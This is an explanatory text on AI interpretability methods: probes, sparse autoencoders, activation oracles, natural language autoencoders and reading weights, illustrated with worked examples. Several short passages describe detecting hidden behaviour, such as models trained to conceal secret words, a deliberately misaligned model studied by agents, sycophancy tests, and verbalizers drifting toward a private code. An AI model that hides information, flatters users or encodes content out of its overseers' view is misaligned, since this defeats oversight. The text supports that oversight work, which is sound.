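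Researchers can test how easily people invent labels by building fake neurons, each combining half of the top examples from one neuron with half from another, unrelated one. They mix these fakes with sets of examples from real neurons. Labellers, either people or language models, then judge whether each set shows one concept, without knowing which sets are fake. Suppose they accept 90% of the real neurons and 40% of the fakes. If they always recognise a true single concept, and accept real mixtures as often as fake ones, then 90% = 100% − 60% × m, where m is the share of mixtures among the real neurons. This gives m ≈ 17%, more than the 10% that the labellers rejected. If they accepted only 5% of the fakes, m would be about 10.5%, close to the 10% rejected.

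Connections between neurons provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. If neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, cats and cars should activate it through many of the same earlier neurons, such as detectors for slanted edges. If it responds to a mixture of concepts, cats should activate it through detectors for ears and whiskers, and cars through detectors for headlights and windscreens.

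A neuron's effect on later layers can matter as much as the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model say "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like a mixture of concepts, but its effect on the output is consistent. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron with no clear pattern in either its inputs or its outputs would be a much stronger candidate for superposition.

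Researchers can distinguish the two explanations more directly if the developer saved copies of the model during training. Under recursive generalization, a neuron should acquire its responses one after another, each close to an earlier one. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find, he saw them begin responding to things close to what they already responded to. A stricter test would choose the neurons at random and have someone who doesn't know the order in which the responses appeared rate how similar each new one was to the existing ones.

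Researchers can also train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. If networks combine unrelated features only because those features don't interfere with each other, each run should produce different combinations. With 1,000 object classes there are 499,500 possible pairs, so if each of a layer's 800 neurons combined two classes at random, any particular pair would appear in about one run out of 600. If a neuron for cats and cars appeared in most runs, random pairing would be a very unlikely explanation. The neuron might represent a shared concept. But every run uses the same pictures, so a background that cats and cars share in them could also produce the pairing each time. Researchers could test for that by repeating the training with different pictures.

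## Finding features that are spread over many units

Some properties have no dedicated neuron, even in a network where most neurons have one meaning. Whether a statement is true, or whether a user wants medical advice, may show up only as small changes in hundreds of neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers who record activations there have to work with directions in activation space.

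A researcher can test whether a single unit captures a feature by comparing the best unit's accuracy on held-out text with that of many units combined. In the 2017 model of Amazon reviews, using all the units was barely more accurate than using the sentiment unit alone. If the best unit had reached 65% and the combination 93%, most of the information would have been in the other units.

Researchers who have a specific property in mind and labelled examples can train a linear probe, or compute the difference between average activations with and without the property, in seconds. If they don't know which properties to look for, they need a method that proposes features, such as a sparse autoencoder. Another language model can quickly describe a few activations in text, but the description may be wrong.

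### The difference between two averages

The simplest direction comes from two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. The researcher averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

d = (average of h with the property) − (average of h without it)

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* uses truthfulness as an example, where d is the average of the activations on several true statements minus the average on similar false ones. A new text's score is d · h, where h is the list of activations on that text. A common threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two sets.

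Suppose a researcher wants a direction for medical text and records three neurons on four texts:

| Text | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score, h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Skin rashes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Football | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooking | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are (2, 2, 1) for the medical texts and (1, 1, 1) for the others, so d = (1, 1, 0). A threshold of 3 on the dot product with d separates the two sets perfectly. No single neuron could do this, because neuron 1 is more active on football than on skin rashes, neuron 2 is more active on cooking than on heart disease, and neuron 3 is equally active on every text.

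The subtraction keeps every average difference between the sets, including unintended ones. If the medical texts come from textbooks and the others from chat forums, d will partly measure formality. Using pairs of texts that differ only in the intended property reduces this problem.

The method also assumes that the property varies along a straight line. Goodfire trained a small model to predict pictures of a car in a valley and found that the activations for different car positions lay along a curve. Moving the activations along the curve made the car move smoothly in the predicted pictures, but moving them in a straight line between the activations for two positions garbled the pictures.

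### Linear probes

The difference between averages ignores how activations vary within each set. Suppose the texts on skin rashes and football are long, and length adds 3 to both neuron 1 and neuron 3:

| Text | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 + h2 | h1 + h2 − h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Skin rashes (long) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Football (long) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooking | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

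The difference between the averages is still (1, 1, 0), and the halfway threshold is now 4.5. This puts both heart disease and football on the wrong side.

A linear probe learns its weights from the labels. It computes the probability that a text has the property:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b to raise p on medical texts and lower it on the others, while the language model's weights stay fixed. On these four texts, training leads to weights in the proportions 1, 1 and −1. With w = (4, 4, −4) and b = −8, the probe gives both medical texts a probability of 0.98 and both other texts 0.02.

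Neuron 3 has the same average in both sets, so the first method gave it no weight. The probe uses the neuron to cancel the effect of length. So a large weight in a probe doesn't mean the neuron itself carries the property.

### Controls for probes

The probe's perfect score on these four texts is worthless as evidence, because a probe with three weights and a bias can fit any labels for four points that don't all lie in one plane. With the 768 entries of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a probe can usually fit 769 texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing a probe therefore requires texts it wasn't trained on.

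A researcher can measure how high a score chance alone can produce by shuffling the labels, retraining the probe and testing it on held-out texts. This is especially useful when the researcher has tried many layers and kept the best. With 100 test texts, the best of 48 independent guessers would be right about 61% of the time, so a score of 61% at the best of 48 layers might be no better than chance. In a stricter version, the researcher gives each word one random label wherever it occurs. A high score then shows that the probe can succeed by memorising words.

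Testing a probe on topics left out of its training data helps show whether it has learned the property or something about the subject matter. Researchers might train a probe for true statements on sentences about cities and chemistry, then test it on sentences about sport as well. If it scores 95% on new sentences about cities but 60% on sport, it has learned something narrower than truth.

Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only the text shows whether the activations add any information. The baseline can be a classifier that counts words, or a language model that is given the passage and answers the same question. If the baseline reaches 94% accuracy and the probe 95%, the researcher could have learned almost as much without inspecting the activations. The comparison matters most when someone claims that a probe has found knowledge that the model doesn't reveal in its output.

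A probe that passes all these tests shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because the probe does some of the computation itself. In the example, the probe calculates h1 + h2 − h3, and the later layers might never combine the neurons that way.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations to test whether it uses the information that probes find. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of sums such as "6+8=", then used the probes' directions to overwrite the sum in questions about months. For "four months after March", the original sum is 7, for July, and changing it to 6 should give June. Across many questions, the answers moved to the months that matched the new sums. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information, since the probes had never trained on months.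 However, they had to enlarge the features tenfold, so the probes may have captured only part of what the model relies on.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them. The encoder decides how much of each direction the vector contains:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

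The decoder adds the chosen directions back together:

x' = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the original vector, x' is the rebuilt one, W_e and W_d are weight matrices, and b_e and b_d are biases. Each column of W_d is a dictionary entry, a fixed direction of length 1. The number f_i measures how active entry i is. Researchers label the entry by looking at the texts where f_i is large, as they do for neurons.

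Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity:

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … )

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the activities smaller.

For example, suppose x = (3, 4), λ = 0.1, the decoder's bias b_d is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two entries can rebuild x exactly with activities of 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 0.7. The third can rebuild it alone with an activity of 5, giving a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the single entry. The penalty also makes activities slightly too small. Lowering 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

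We normally can't recover thousands of features from a few hundred numbers, because many combinations of features would fit. Under suitable conditions, we can if only a few features are active at once, and this sparsity also makes superposition efficient. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea through earlier work on word vectors. It cites an experiment by Faruqui and colleagues in which people tried to pick the odd word out of a list. People were right 57% of the time when the lists came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse ones.

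The researcher has to choose the width (the number of dictionary entries) and the sparsity (how few of them are active at once). A narrow dictionary merges related features, while a wide one may split a single feature into many. A stronger sparsity penalty leaves fewer active entries to read but makes the reconstruction worse. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as keeping only the 32 most active entries for each token.

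### The 2023 result and the problems found since

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors. They focused on one with 4,096 entries and found that its entries were typically easier to interpret than neurons. Some entries stopped responding to anything during training, so the team periodically reset them to fit vectors that the dictionary was rebuilding badly.

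Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful ways of finding sparse features because they worried that these could extract features the model itself can't access. They also looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

The lack of a reliable measure became a serious problem. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 entries from each autoencoder, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages fitted each label. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for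 trained and random weights overlapped, even though the random networks had learned nothing.

The control in this experiment suggests an explanation. When Heap and colleagues gave each token in the trained model a new random starting vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. In the networks with random weights, the same word always starts from the same vector, and the random layers seem to preserve enough of that vector for the autoencoder to find. An entry that responds only to "the" is easy to label correctly, but the label doesn't describe anything the network learned.

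Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks with another measure, how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features become more abstract, while most entries in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The label scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Autoencoders may therefore still find something real, but a high average label score needs to be compared with the score from a random-weight network. The same check would be useful for neuron labels.

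Dictionaries can also differ from one training run to the next, even on the same activations. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation. Suppose a model represents temperature along a curve. One dictionary might have entries near 0°, 10° and 20°, and another near 5°, 15° and 25°, and both could rebuild the activations equally well. This explanation would make the differences less worrying, but Bhalla and colleagues don't measure how many of them it accounts for. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. An entry that reappears in several runs is a better candidate for further work.

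Simpler methods have also matched autoencoders on practical tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents succeed. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often found the cause almost immediately by searching for the right phrase. Google DeepMind also found autoencoders disappointing. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which weakens the original reason for using autoencoders.

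Autoencoders are still useful for forming hypotheses, especially when researchers don't know what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes using them to find features in worrying transcripts, but notes that many entries track syntax or particular words, and that each token has its own set of active entries. If 32 entries are active per token, a 500-token reply produces 16,000 activations to read.

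One experiment in the same update averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In a test conversation, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary entries concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged entry concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged entries as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using averaged entries, compared with 95% using ordinary ones. Averaging therefore captures the general character of a conversation better but loses its details.

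### Features that need several dimensions

A single direction can't represent every property well. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle. If Monday is day 0, Tuesday is day 1 and so on, the position of day α is:

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A researcher who looked only at the first coordinate couldn't tell them apart. A circular probe learns two directions at once and predicts both coordinates.

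Two directions may represent two separate one-dimensional features instead of a single two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case, and directions for different dog breeds an example of the second. The team found the circles by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then testing whether each group could be split.

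Finding a structure like these circles doesn't reveal what the model uses it for. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each answered about 30 correctly. In these two models, Engels and colleagues replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so these models do use the circle to identify the day in the question.

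Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B counts forward by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. To answer "What is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 contributes to the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The circle for the answer appears only several layers later.

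Positions between the days on the circle are also easy to misread as times of day. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" moves it towards Wednesday, as would happen if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but measured at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

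Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. So a probe might recover a little information about the time from the circle, but the model takes the time from somewhere else.

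The researchers also examined almost 50,000 passages of web text that ended in a weekday. When they compared the same passage with each of the seven weekdays at the end, they found that the passage shifted the activations for all seven days together. This common shift caused most of the spread that had seemed to fill the gaps between days. After they subtracted it, seven separate clusters remained, which supports their view that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle. Colours or temperatures may behave differently, because they are not naturally separate as weekdays are.

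Curved features are hard to find with sparse autoencoders because each dictionary entry may cover only a small piece of the curve. Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The autoencoder's entries along it had labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "The word 'correlation'", and none of the labels mentioned rhyme. Researchers can look for groups of entries with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did. Bhalla and colleagues found that similar directions aren't always enough to identify these groups, so they also look for entries that tend to be active together or are rarely active together.

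### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained further to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher might insert activations from a film review into the oracle and ask, "Is this a positive sentiment?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles for four models, training each oracle from a copy of the model it would study.

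The question contains a placeholder token for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the recorded vector v to the placeholder's own vector h:

h' = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so vectors from different layers have a similar strength. The oracle then processes the question as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle answered questions about a conversation in which the model had a special instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text's properties, including its sentiment and whether it was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. Any text can provide examples for this task without human labels.

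The main tests used models with secrets that didn't appear in the text. Some models had learned to give hints about a word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four tasks of this general kind, the oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only talked to the model. In another test, the models had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle had to name a person's favourite food from the model's activations on little more than that person's name. Accuracy on such questions was about 14% for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles extracted some information, but most of their answers in these harder tests were wrong.

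Later tests were less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby words from the activation and uses them to answer. If those words reveal the answer, a researcher could find it by reading the text, without an oracle.

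Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train this habit away. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's average score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But oracles trained for specific classification tasks never did better than linear probes, so probes remain the better choice for properties that researchers can label.

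Bauer and colleagues also found that some poor results came from the scoring. Their Qwen oracles tended to answer "No" to everything, and their accuracy was 50% on a test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Comparing the logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Results also depended on the number of activations. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50, higher than a model that read the full text.

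### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows most of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this requirement with two language models that work together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their shared loss is the average of:

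‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

If a description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. The team measures reconstruction quality as the share of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the share is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text snippets. The verbalizer learns to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor learns to turn the summaries back into activations. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. In the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and learns to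 favour those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance.

The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved, which suggests that the models were developing a private code. To check the finished versions, the team paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

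The team then tested the descriptions in five settings where they had good reason to expect the activations to contain particular information. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only a little, as in one classification test where it rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but not that the method works better than reading the text.

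Editing the description of an activation can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description already mentioned the word. The team changed the rabbit references to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's residual stream. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme that fit the mouse version. This is evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

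The method takes a lot of compute, which limits how widely researchers can apply it. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The method then generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Researchers usually have to choose a few passages to describe.

### Noticing an invented answer

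Oracles and verbalizers are language models, so they can produce a fluent answer even when the activation doesn't contain the information they were asked for. Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and didn't become rarer during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

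General themes in the descriptions were right more often than names, quotations and other details, though many false details were related to the real subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims had a larger effect on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

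With an oracle, a researcher can ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree. Bauer and colleagues tested this on the secret-word models, where single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the cases. The filter therefore gave a correct answer in about 18% of all cases, so disagreement among samples doesn't show that the information is missing.

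The wording of a question can also produce agreement. "Is the model hiding something?" suggests an answer to the oracle, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. To test for this, a researcher can ask the opposite question, or ask the same question about activations from an unrelated text. If the oracle still answers that the model is hiding something, the answer probably has little to do with the activations. A verbalizer is not given such a question, so an unexpected theme in its description is somewhat better evidence.

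Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' findings about false claims all concern the input text, which a reader can check. A claim that the model "suspects a trap" can't be checked that way, and it could recur at ten tokens because the verbalizer repeats the same mistake. A researcher can treat the claim as a hypothesis, collect texts where the suspicion should be strong or weak, and train a probe with the usual controls. If the probe succeeds on new topics and the text-only baseline fails, the activations contain something that tracks the suspicion. The next step is to change it and see whether the model behaves differently.

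## Reading the weights without running the model

Probes, autoencoders and activation oracles all start from activations, so they reveal only what the model computes on the chosen texts. The weights also contain the causes of behaviour that no text has yet triggered, and in principle someone could find them there. But a large model has billions of unlabelled weights, and most mean very little individually.

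### Why one weight means little by itself

In the two-neuron brightness network, swapping h1 and h2 along with their input and output weights changes the stored lists but not the network's answers. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is about 10^9,381 for the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small. A neuron's number therefore only identifies it within that model. Researchers who compare two separately trained networks have to match up the neurons first, because neuron 12 in one has no special relationship with neuron 12 in the other.

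The size of a ReLU neuron's weights is partly arbitrary too. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c, divide its output weights by c, and leave the network's answers unchanged. With c = 10 for the first neuron, the brightness network becomes:

h1 = ReLU(20x1 − 10x2 − 5)

A = 0.3h1 − h2

B = −0.1h1 + 2h2

On the picture (1, 0.5), h1 is 10 instead of 1, but the logits are still 3 and −1. In the original network, the two neurons' lists of input weights have the same length, √5 (the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the rescaled network, h1's list is ten times longer. The length of a neuron's input weights times the length of its output weights is a better measure because rescaling doesn't change it. This product is about 7.1 for h1 and 5 for h2 in both networks.

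Other designs also let us change the weights without changing what the model computes. In a gated neuron, we can multiply the weighted sum outside the smooth curve by any number except zero and divide the output weights by the same number. If that number is negative, the neuron's two poles swap, so "the positive pole" has no fixed meaning across models. In an attention head, the matrices that produce queries and keys affect the scores only through their product, so many pairs of matrices give identical attention. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth curve for which the ReLU rescaling is only approximate, but researchers can still reorder them freely.

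Even the product of the two lengths is a poor guide to which neurons matter most. Suppose we add h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 5) to the brightness network, with output weights of 1,000. It would rank first by weight size, but neither brightness can exceed 1, so h3 is never active and has no effect. A neuron's importance also depends on how often and how strongly it is active, which can't be determined without knowing the inputs. At the other extreme, super weights have a large effect, but researchers find them by looking for spikes in activations, not by sorting weights by size.

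### Starting from the ends

Researchers begin with the weights that connect directly to a network's inputs and outputs, because they already know what those inputs and outputs represent. In an image classifier, the input weights of a first-layer neuron form a small image. If the positive weights lie on one side of a slanted line and the negative weights on the other, the neuron responds to an edge at that angle.

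In a language model, the readable end is usually the vocabulary. If v is the fixed vector that a neuron writes to the residual stream and W_U is the unembedding, the product

W_U v

is a list with one number per token, which estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit directly. For GPT-2 XL, it takes a vector of 1,600 numbers and gives about 50,000. If the largest entries are " Paris", " Lyon" and " Marseille", the researcher has a hypothesis about the neuron without having run the model on a single text. The estimate leaves out any indirect effect through later layers, so it works best for neurons near the end of the model.

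Multiplying the embedding table by a neuron's input weights shows which tokens would activate the neuron if their embeddings reached it unchanged. This works best for neurons in early layers.

For attention heads, the products connect one token to another. If e_i and e_j are the starting vectors of two tokens, then before any adjustment for position

e_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_j

estimates how strongly a head at token i attends to token j, and

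W_U W_O W_V e_j

estimates which output tokens the head makes more likely when it does. Here W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's query, key, value and output matrices. If the second product is largest for token j itself, and this is true of most tokens, the head copies.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out this framework in 2021. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, describes its best-known use, the induction head. An induction head continues a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" it predicts "B". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next. A researcher can look for such a pair by multiplying the earlier head's output and value matrices by the later head's key matrix. An unusually large product suggests that the later head attends based on what the earlier head wrote.

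Multiplying through a layer of neurons is riskier because of the nonlinear function. In the brightness network, multiplying through as if both neurons were active gives the margin 11x1 − 10x2 − 2. But the second neuron is inactive on the picture (1, 0), so the formula gives a margin of 9 when the real margin is 6. In a network with thousands of neurons per layer, a different subset is active on each input, so one product can't describe what the layer does on every input.

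### Singular values

A product of two matrices can easily have millions of entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts, from strongest to weakest:

W = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the direction v the input contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and writes the result along the direction u. All the vectors have length 1, the v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. If a few singular values are far larger than the rest, their parts usually produce most of the matrix's output, and a researcher can study those first.

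The first layer of the brightness network has the input weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its singular values are 3, for the direction (1, −1)/√2, and 1, for the direction (1, 1)/√2. The first direction is the difference in brightness between the two halves, and the second is their total brightness. The layer therefore amplifies the difference three times as much as the total, which makes sense for a network whose output indicates which half is brighter.

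Reordering neurons doesn't change the singular values, but rescaling a ReLU neuron does, so researchers prefer to decompose matrix products that rescaling can't affect. They also compare the singular values with those of a random matrix. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random numbers with variance 1/1,000 has singular values from near 0 to about 2, so a largest value of 2 is expected by chance, but a value of 20 indicates structure.

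SVD also forces its directions to be perpendicular, even though a network's mechanisms may not be. Goodfire has tried to avoid this with VPD, which learns to split a model's weight matrices into simpler parts and estimates each part's causal importance. It divided the 24 matrices of one network into about 10,000 parts. Some parts span several attention heads, which researchers usually have to study one at a time. These parts include mechanisms that attend to the previous token or to syntactic boundaries.

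### The network that adds modulo 113

The classic success of this approach is Nanda, Chan and colleagues' analysis of a small transformer. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes how they reverse-engineered the network, which was trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (addition modulo 113). For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The researchers trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those quickly, but began to answer the other pairs correctly only after much more training.

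They began with the embedding, which holds one vector for each number. The researchers used a Fourier transform to express these vectors as sums of waves:

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

Here a is the number and k, from 1 to 56, is the frequency. All 56 frequencies are about equally strong in an untrained embedding, but a handful of them made up almost all of the trained one. The output end of the network had matching structure. Multiplying the unembedding by the neurons' output weights gives a matrix with a row for each possible answer, and this matrix consisted almost entirely of ten directions, the cosine and sine waves of frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

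Waves at both ends suggested an algorithm. Write w for 2πk/113. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and school trigonometry combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a logit that grows with

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

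This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Because the waves repeat every 113 steps, the network needs no separate step for the modulo operation.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, those scores become 5 and about 1.4, because different wrong answers score high at different frequencies.

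The weights at the two ends of the network did not establish what happened in between. To confirm that the attention heads and neurons multiplied the waves, the researchers ran the network on all 12,769 pairs and found that most neurons followed products of waves of a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's logits made its predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies made them slightly better.

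These checks turned out to be necessary, because a circle in the embedding is consistent with more than one algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks with equally circular embeddings can use a different algorithm, which adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates.

The researchers also had advantages that they would lack with a language model. They could run every possible input, and they knew enough mathematics to try a Fourier transform, whereas no equivalent is known for features of language such as sarcasm.

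### Token lengths in gpt-oss

Weights can also preserve traces of the training data. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models but not the training data. A blog post later that year, *What GPT-OSS Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, made inferences about that data from the length of each token's vector in the embedding table, which has about 200,000 rows.

If a token never appears in the training text, its row receives no gradient and changes only through weight decay, which many training procedures use to shrink weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate η and a decay rate λ, T steps multiply the row's length by about e^(−ηλT). For example, with η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 50,000 steps, the row shrinks to about 22% of its starting length.

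The post describes a separate cluster of about 936 tokens with unusually short vectors. As the explanation predicts, the cluster included reserved tokens that have no use yet and bytes that never occur in valid text. More surprisingly, some Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites had fairly long vectors, which suggests they appeared in the model's training data.

The length of a token's embedding vector adds evidence that the model saw the token during training. The token's presence in the vocabulary doesn't show this, because developers can build the vocabulary from a different collection of text. The length doesn't reveal how often the model saw the token, since it also depends on the vector's starting value, the training settings and the contexts in which the token appeared. Supporting the inference also required prompting OpenAI's models to see which of the phrases they recognised.

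### Connections that exist only on paper

For the middle layers of a language model, researchers can calculate links between features from weights alone. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this in *Circuit Insights* (2025) with a method called WeightLens. It uses transcoders, which are networks that learn to imitate a layer of neurons using a large set of sparse features. Each feature has one vector for reading from the residual stream and another for writing to it. The strength of the link from an early feature to a later one is the dot product of the early feature's writing vector and the later one's reading vector:

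link = d_early · e_late

WeightLens describes each feature using unusually strong links and the feature's strongest connections to input and output tokens. It needs no collection of example texts. For features that respond to a particular token whatever the context, its descriptions match or beat those of methods that use activations. Features that depend on context are harder to describe because attention supplies part of their input, which changes with every text.

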